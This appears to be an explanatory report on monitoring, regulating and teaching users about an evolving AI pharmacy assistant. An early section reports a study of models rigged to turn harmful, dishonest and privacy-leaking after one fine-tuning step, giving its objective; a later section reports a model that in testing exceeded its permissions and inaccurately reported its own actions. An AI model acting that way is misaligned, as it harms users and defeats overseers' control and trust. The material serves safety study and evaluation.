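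A toy model with two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, illustrates the idea. Its output equals its input if both weights are 1, and also if $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, so no tester could distinguish the two versions by their outputs. Suppose an engineer trains each version for one step to output 0.9 when the input is 1. With a squared-error loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-0.9)^2$ and a step size of 0.01, each weight falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × the other weight.

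| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.999 and 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.9999 and 0.09 | 0.900 |

The same training step moved the second version about fifty times as far. A large network has so many weights that a saboteur can also choose what it outputs after the step, such as instructions for making a bomb. According to the proof, the number of forbidden answers a saboteur can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of spare weights.

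Bakman and colleagues then rigged two real language models, using a slightly different method. They trained the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta;\ \text{good answers}) + L\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta;\ \text{harmless data});\ \text{bad answers}\big).$$

The first term rewards good behaviour now. The second rewards bad behaviour after one training step, of size $\eta$, on 32 ordinary instructions. The results for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent, were these:

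| Version | Safe answers to harmful requests | Trivia answers correct | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the step | 97.5 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary, after it | 97.3 | 58.2 | 0 |
| Rigged, before the step | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 |
| Rigged, after it | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 |

The trivia column measures honesty, since the researchers had trained the rigged model to give false answers after the step. Other general instructions usually triggered the bad behaviour too, but mathematics problems hardly did. Someone who tested the model after a trial update on mathematics would have found almost nothing wrong.

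Bakman and colleagues built these models to show that such a fault is possible, and they don't claim that it arises in normal training. The ordinary versions hardly changed after the same step. Most operators are more likely to face gradual erosion over a long course of fine-tuning, as in the experiments by Bach and colleagues. A sudden fault matters more to a company that downloads a model from an unknown source and fine-tunes it. In either case, the pharmacy still has to test its own version, because the supplier's test results apply only to the supplier's version.

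### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose the current version of the assistant breaks clause 14 in 1% of conversations about children's doses, or 40 times a week. The pharmacy would want to know if the update raised that to 2%. The number of conversations it must mark for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

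Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two violation rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The result is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300.$$

Only the 4,000 weekly conversations about children's doses count.

| Customers on the new version | Relevant conversations a week | Time to reach 2,300 |
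|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 11.5 weeks |
| 25% | 1,000 | 2.3 weeks |
| 50% | 2,000 | 8 days |

Marking 2,300 conversations from each version, at two minutes apiece, would take a pharmacist about 153 hours. The pharmacy will probably not do that for every update. With 400 per version, it could reliably detect a rise in the breach rate from 1% to about 4%, or 160 breaches a week. Running the update on 5% of conversations for a week or two can therefore reveal a very large rise in breaches, but can't reliably detect a doubling.

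Replaying real questions to both versions makes each question more informative, because the pharmacist can compare the two answers to it. In the best case, where the new version repeats the old failures and also fails on another 1% of questions, about 800 questions are enough to detect the increase. Customers don't see the new answers, but a replay can't show how they would have replied to them, so it works best for the opening question of a conversation.

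A company that updates its product every five hours, as Cursor does, has plenty of conversations but too little time for people to read them. Marking 4,600 of them before each release would take about 31 reviewers working without a break. The company has to rely on automated measures, such as whether an edit stays in the code, and have people check samples afterwards.

Frequent releases also make false alarms more common and gradual changes harder to detect. With 33 versions a week, a 5% false-alarm rate produces one or two false alarms a week, and engineers may start to ignore them. A real rise from 1% to 2%, spread evenly over the week, adds only 0.03 points per version. Detecting one such step would take about 1.7 million conversations per version, while detecting the full rise by comparing the latest version with the one from a week earlier would take 2,300. An operator should therefore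 keep an old version as a fixed reference and compare each release with it as well as with the previous release.

### When tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards in internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help, but in testing it tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back, and it sometimes inaccurately reported what it had done.

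According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions improvements, including in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but OpenAI still cancelled the launch. The gain and the failures may be connected, since a model that is slower to give up has more occasions to overstep its permission.

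The press accounts give no scores, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short. The decision also followed months of public incidents involving OpenAI's agents, so we can't infer from it what a company would do with the same results after fewer such incidents. In one of them, an experimental model got into an Australian health system's database. Testing agents that can use tools is risky even before release, so the developer has to contain them from the first test onwards.

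### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes several of these steps compulsory for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for purposes such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and some AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. An assistant that works out doses could conceivably count as a medical device, so the pharmacy would need legal advice.

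Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. *Article 72* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to monitor the system for as long as it is in use. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data that lets it judge whether the system still complies with the Act, so customer satisfaction figures alone wouldn't be enough. It must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation.

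Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the other relevant articles as they now stand. Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loop. Article 17 requires written procedures for testing before, during and after development, including how often the tests are run, and a record of which staff are responsible. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Rolling back to an earlier version could satisfy that duty if that version complies.

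The Act does not make clear which updates count as continued learning. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes it as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. Cursor's five-hour cycle comes close to this description. The pharmacy retrains every few months and has people approve the result, so Article 15's rule on feedback loops may not cover it. Its customers' ratings could still bias its training data in the same way.

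The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 72 is in another chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so in practice it seems to be delayed until the same dates.

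The Omnibus also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, instead of the binding template that the original Act had called for by February 2026. Article 15's rule on feedback loops remains.

The new dates give companies a reason to avoid making large corrections to old systems. Orrick notes that a system for one of the listed uses that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A large correction may therefore bring an old system under requirements that it would otherwise avoid. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

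### Changes approved in advance

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Other companies can also trigger new duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of someone applying a system designed for a low-risk use in a high-risk area.

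Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in its pre-Omnibus wording, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The Omnibus amended surrounding parts of the law, but the definition of substantial modification still excludes changes planned in the original assessment.

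The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. In its December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and keeps the device within its intended use.

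The FDA's version covers both manual and automatic updates, so it would suit quarterly retraining better than the EU's exemption for systems that learn. It also always requires a regulator to review the plan. In the EU, providers of most systems on the high-risk list carry out the conformity assessment themselves, though an outside body generally has to assess medical devices.

If the pharmacy had such a plan, it might cover retraining every three months on answers that pharmacists had approved. The protocol would set the release requirements before anyone saw the results. These might be at least 298 correct referrals out of 300, at least 95 correct answers out of 100, and a drop of no more than two points on any topic in the regression tests. A version that missed any of these would not be released.

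Clause 14 is harder to include in a plan. In January the pharmacy could have described how it would retrain the assistant to follow its existing rules more closely, but not a rule that nobody had yet written. It might have planned for a general kind of change, such as referring more questions to a pharmacist, and set the tests for it in advance. Letting the assistant answer questions it used to refer would add risks that the original assessment had not considered, and would probably need a new assessment.

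## Teaching users: what they need to know and whether it works

The pharmacy's customers take no part in its tests or release decisions. They only notice that the assistant gave them a dose in millilitres in March but told them to see a pharmacist in April. What they know about the assistant affects whether they act on a wrong answer, whether they report it, and how they rate a correct one. Shop staff need to know more, because customers bring the assistant's answers to the counter and ask whether to believe them.

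AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use an AI system sensibly and recognise its errors. When the standard for a system keeps changing, teaching has three aims, and the pharmacy might pursue them like this:

| Aim | What customers need | What staff need | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant within its limits | What to check before acting on an answer | Which questions the assistant may answer under the current specification | Customers as they ask, staff before they first use it |
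| Notice and report faults | Where to report a wrong answer, and what the pharmacy does with the report | Real breaches and near misses, marked by a pharmacist | Customers beside the answer, staff in training and after each new kind of incident |
| Know what has changed | The new rule, its date and what to do instead | The same, plus any old advice that no longer applies | Customers when the change first affects them, staff before it starts |

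### Using the assistant within its limits

Chat services often display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The warning applies to every answer, so it can't help users decide which answers to check. More detailed warnings can have the same weakness. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed people a series of cards about specific risks of using language models for health questions, each with an example. Afterwards, many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how.

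A useful lesson gives users a specific action to take. If a customer asks whether she can take two cold remedies together, "check whether both boxes list paracetamol" will help her more than "consult a professional".

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that teachers should explicitly aim for calibrated trust, meaning confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. Too little trust can also do harm. A customer who ignores a correct warning about those two remedies might take a double dose of paracetamol.

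People already adjust their trust to some extent. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from ChatGPT. One respondent reported trusting the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, and 70–80% when it had to be correct. This person considered the stakes, but users also need to know where the system tends to fail. The pharmacy can learn this from its audits. If the assistant often overlooks an age that a customer mentions late in the conversation, staff should know to ask about it.

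### Noticing and reporting faults

About two thirds of the ChatGPT users in that survey had noticed a false answer, and another 14% of users didn't know whether they had ever received one. Of those who had noticed one, 58% recognised it mainly by its poor quality, a sign that is missing when a well-written answer gives the wrong dose. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants thought some of the example responses were fine until the cards explained what was wrong with them.

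This suggests using plausible-looking faults to teach people. The pharmacy could show its shop staff twenty real conversations, ten of which break clause 14, ask them to find the breaches, and then give them a pharmacist's verdicts. The other ten should include near misses, such as the small woman who gives her own weight as 45 kilos. This exercise suits staff better than parents, who have little reason to report a correct dose that the rule forbids.

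The feedback form can help teach customers. After a thumbs-down, it could offer a choice of reasons, such as "I wanted a dose", "I couldn't reach a pharmacist" and "The information was wrong". Suppose 100 of the 144 customers who mark down a correct referral choose the first reason. Staff can then start with the other 48 of the week's 148 marked-down conversations, though they should still check the 100 in case some customers chose the wrong reason.

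### Telling people what has changed

OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to announce even small updates and their known limitations. A public announcement helps people who follow such news, but a parent with a feverish child will probably never see it. She needs the information when the assistant first refers her:

> Since 1 April, our pharmacists work out all medicine doses for children under 16. You can call one now on the number below.

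The note gives the date, the rule and an alternative. When a child may have taken too much medicine, clause 14 requires the emergency number to come before anything else, so the note should come after it.

With this note, more parents might call the number instead of repeating the question. Fewer might press thumbs-down, because they would no longer think the assistant had broken. The pharmacy can test both hypotheses by adding the note to a random half of its 3,600 weekly referrals.

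If the note halved the share of referrals that parents mark down, from 4% to 2%, the pharmacy would need about 1,140 referrals with the note and 1,140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have those in under five days, but should run the test for a full week to include a weekend. It should also count calls to the pharmacist, since a parent who gives up quietly doesn't mark the referral down.

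Even if the note worked, the ratings wouldn't be safe to train on, because parents would still mark down 2% of correct referrals but only 1% of forbidden doses.

The note could also lead some parents to lie about a child's age. A parent who learns that the limit is 16 can start a new chat and say that her son is 17. The pharmacy should check how often customers give a higher age for a child after a referral, and compare the halves with and without the note. If this happens more often with the note, the pharmacy could remove the exact age from it and still explain that pharmacists now handle children's doses.

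### A tutorial and a school workshop

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word, then imitate model answers, and then choose which of two responses would earn the higher reward. Their score rises or falls with their performance. Some examples concern stereotypes and persuasion.

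The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial (141) or a video about the history of AI (133). Each participant then chatted with a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it had labelled "Featured".

On a ten-question self-assessment, the tutorial group rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average and the video group rated theirs at 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The tutorial also reduced the odds of a chatbot persuading someone by 42%. A chatbot that would persuade 50 of 100 people without the tutorial would persuade about 37 with it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval ranging from a 1% reduction to a 66% reduction.

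The effect on persuasion is hard to explain. Neither people's literacy scores nor their trust predicted whether they were persuaded. The tutorial may have taught something the questionnaire did not measure. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial reduced persuasion by the charity's chatbot as well as the malicious one, which suggests general resistance more than good judgment. In the hotel scenario, tutorial participants rated the chatbot as more truthful than other participants did, even though it was promoting certain hotels. Participants also knew that nobody would take their money.

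One participant said the tutorial had shown them their part in training AI. That is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test whether participants became better at rating ordinary answers afterwards.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on a more specific skill, judging prompts and answers. At a French middle school, 76 students aged about 13 to 15 spent two hours learning how language models work and fail. They also practised the skill on subjects other than science. Two days later, they and 40 untaught students each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the students didn't know that three of the six prompts left out necessary details.

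| Result | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The second row covers only students who accepted a vague prompt, and these students may have differed between the two groups. Combining the first two rows largely avoids that problem. Taught students rejected the vague prompt or followed it up in roughly 79% of cases, compared with 52% for the others.

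Students who took the workshop were not reliably better at telling vague prompts from good ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act when they noticed a problem. Untaught students often did worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, so advice to "question the machine" could backfire without practice in doing so.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for example in science ability. Another 27 students took the workshop but missed the test. Puppart and Aru (2025), whom Clerc and colleagues cite, report that their own short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

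### Lower trust without surer decisions

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is closer to the pharmacy's situation because it concerns health. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups, 384 people in total, saw risk cards. The cards were either general or specific to health, and came with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Everyone then watched the same five scripted health conversations and answered questions about them.

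The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it further than general ones. But people became no more confident in deciding when to use a language model (3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could easily be chance). The cards shifted people's preference towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred the language model with or without the cards.

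Adding an explanation of how the models work had no significant effect on trust or confidence. This is a problem for Haritz and colleagues' argument that people without such understanding have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on a system. But a few cards may teach too little, because prior knowledge did seem to matter. Everyone had taken a two-question quiz on language models at the start. Among people who saw only the usual warning, those with the lowest scores trusted the models most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought low scorers' trust and confidence closer to those of people who scored higher. Only people with high scores became more confident after seeing the cards.

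These group differences come from exploratory analyses of several personal traits, most of which had no effect, and the quiz was very short. They still suggest that one notice will not suit everyone. A customer who knows little about AI may need to know which number to call, while a pharmacist can use an explanation of why the assistant overlooks ages.

It is also unclear whether the drop in trust was an improvement. Cards about failures would probably lower trust in a good system as well as a bad one, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people then accepted correct answers and rejected incorrect ones. People can also be confident in a decision that is wrong.

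Some participants dismissed the cards because they didn't match their own experience. One objected that language models do sometimes give their sources. Another, who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, attributed the poor example answers to the use of a free service. Teaching material about a model can also go out of date, just as a specification can. If the pharmacy still warns people about a fault it fixed in June, they may believe its other warnings less.

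### Learning from outcomes

People may need a course, because experience alone may not teach them when an assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn this from experience only under conditions that everyday users seldom have.

In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. After every conversation, the researchers gave the student the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the student's original choice. Students whose earlier advice had always been correct adopted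 the adviser's answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% for those whose earlier advice had always been wrong.

So they did learn, but not much. The student had been unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure without ever learning the correct answers. Advisers that had always been wrong were now as persuasive as those that had always been right. Jones and colleagues give these headline figures for how often people followed the advice:

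| Adviser's record | People learned the correct answers | People did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The instructions in the first experiment warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Most students with a consistently wrong adviser still followed it on the last question. The experiments used an adviser that deliberately argued for false answers, which is a harsher test than an ordinary assistant that makes occasional mistakes.

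A parent is usually in the same position as the students in the second experiment. If the assistant gives a dose that is slightly too low and her son recovers anyway, she will never find out about the mistake. The pharmacy can supply some of this missing feedback by contacting customers with the correct answer when an audit turns up a wrong one. This may prevent harm and teach the customer something about the assistant. The exercise with twenty conversations gives shop staff the same kind of feedback.

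This also makes it important to announce a new model. A shop worker may have learned over six months that the assistant is reliable about hay fever tablets, but she learned this from one version. Her experience may no longer apply after the June update, and she would see no sign of that in the chat window. Staff should hear which topics improved or got worse in the regression tests, and repeat the exercise with answers from the new version.

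Students in the first experiment were fairly good at judging how often the adviser had been wrong, but not at judging why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them. A report form should therefore ask customers what the assistant told them and what happened next, and leave engineers to work out the cause.

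### What the four studies measured

| Study | Knowledge | Trust | Behaviour | Time until the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Self-rated, higher after the tutorial | Fell equally in both groups | Gave in less often to staged persuasion | Same session |
| Clerc and colleagues | Not tested | No reliable change | Questioned vague prompts and weak answers more | Two days |
| Zhou and colleagues | Short quiz beforehand only | Fell | Not tested | Same session |
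| Jones and colleagues | Not taught | Rated a consistently wrong adviser as less reliable, given feedback | Followed a wrong adviser less, given feedback | Same session |

An operator should measure behaviour to find out whether its teaching works. In the school, students' opinions of AI and of their own thinking had almost no relation to their final scores. In the tutorial study, self-rated literacy did not predict who resisted persuasion. A pharmacy that asked its staff after a course how confident they were in using the assistant would learn little about whether they could spot a breach of clause 14.

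None of the studies followed people for more than two days. The pharmacy's rule will apply for years, and its customers may ask about a child's dose only twice a winter, so they could well forget an April lesson by December. A note beside the referral avoids that problem because it appears each time, although people may stop reading it.

The studies also looked only at the people who were taught, not at any deployed system that learned from them. Teaching could improve a system by giving it better feedback, but only if people remember the lesson, apply it when they rate an answer, and do so in large enough numbers to change the operator's training data.

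The pharmacy could test this without releasing anything. It would show the explanatory note to a random half of its customers for three months and train one small reward model on each half's ratings. Both models would then score the same set of correct referrals and forbidden doses. If the model trained on ratings from customers who saw the note ranked the referrals higher than the other model did, the note would have improved the feedback. If both models still scored the forbidden doses above the referrals, the pharmacy would know not to train on either set of ratings.

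### What the EU requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to promote AI literacy among the people who work for them. The Digital Omnibus rewrote this article. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The old article required providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The new one requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows both versions. White & Case's summary of the new duty still refers to "a sufficient level", but those words are no longer in the article.

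Replacing "ensure" with "support" changes the duty, but by less than those words suggest, because the old text already limited it with "to their best extent". Suppose a shop assistant completes the pharmacy's training and then tells a father that he can rely on the chatbot for his toddler's dose. Under the old text, someone might have argued that the training had not brought her to a sufficient level. Under the new text, the question is whether the pharmacy took suitable measures, given her background, the chatbot's purpose and the people it serves.

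Both versions cover staff and others who operate or use the system on the organisation's behalf. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives contractors and service providers as examples. For the pharmacy, these people would include an agency pharmacist who audits conversations and an outside engineer who maintains the filter. Parents use the assistant for themselves, so Article 4 doesn't require the pharmacy to teach them anything. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons", but a definition alone doesn't create a duty to train them.

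The article applies to ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems, and to organisations of every size. The postponement of the high-risk duties does not affect it. The pharmacy therefore has to comply now, even if its assistant turns out not to be a medical device.

Companies can largely decide for themselves how to comply. The Bundesnetzagentur says they need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. It recommends that they work out who uses which system and for what, design the training around that, keep records and check whether the training worked. It also recommends refresher training when a system or its use changes. For the pharmacy, that would mean training before clause 14 takes effect and again before the June update. The records matter because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

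The new article also requires the Commission and member states to help companies comply. The Commission must publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations with common objectives. These examples and recommendations may eventually make it clearer what "support" means.

### Does teaching shift responsibility to users?

A company that teaches its customers to check everything may come to treat every failure as the customer's fault. Zhou and colleagues' participants were divided about this. One blamed privacy problems on users who share too much. Another wanted every risky health conversation to end by telling the user to see a real doctor, and a third pointed out that nobody had decided who is liable when AI is wrong.

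The case against relying on users is strong wherever the operator can prevent the error. Suppose the assistant gives 400 parents a forbidden dose each week. A lesson that reaches 30% of them and persuades half of those it reaches to ignore the dose would leave 340 who might act on it. A filter that catches 90% of the doses would leave 40, without anyone having to do anything. Relying on users' judgment is also unfair, since in Zhou and colleagues' experiment the people who knew least about language models trusted them most.

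Users can see some errors that nobody else can. Suppose a woman asks whether she can take a hay fever tablet with "the white ones from my doctor". The assistant assumes the white ones are for blood pressure and gives an answer that would be correct if they were. A pharmacist who audits the conversation may see nothing wrong, because only the woman can read the name on the packet. Similarly, a pharmacy may need a customer to tell it that nobody answered its night phone number.

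This reply justifies asking customers for information that only they have, but not asking them to check doses against a rulebook, which the pharmacy can do better. It also leaves the pharmacy responsible for building an assistant that asks what the white tablets are, and for acting on customers' reports that the assistant didn't ask.

Customers' complaints cannot replace the weekly audit either, because people in the trust trap that Tomašev and colleagues describe are content with an assistant that has fallen behind changing standards, as they have themselves.
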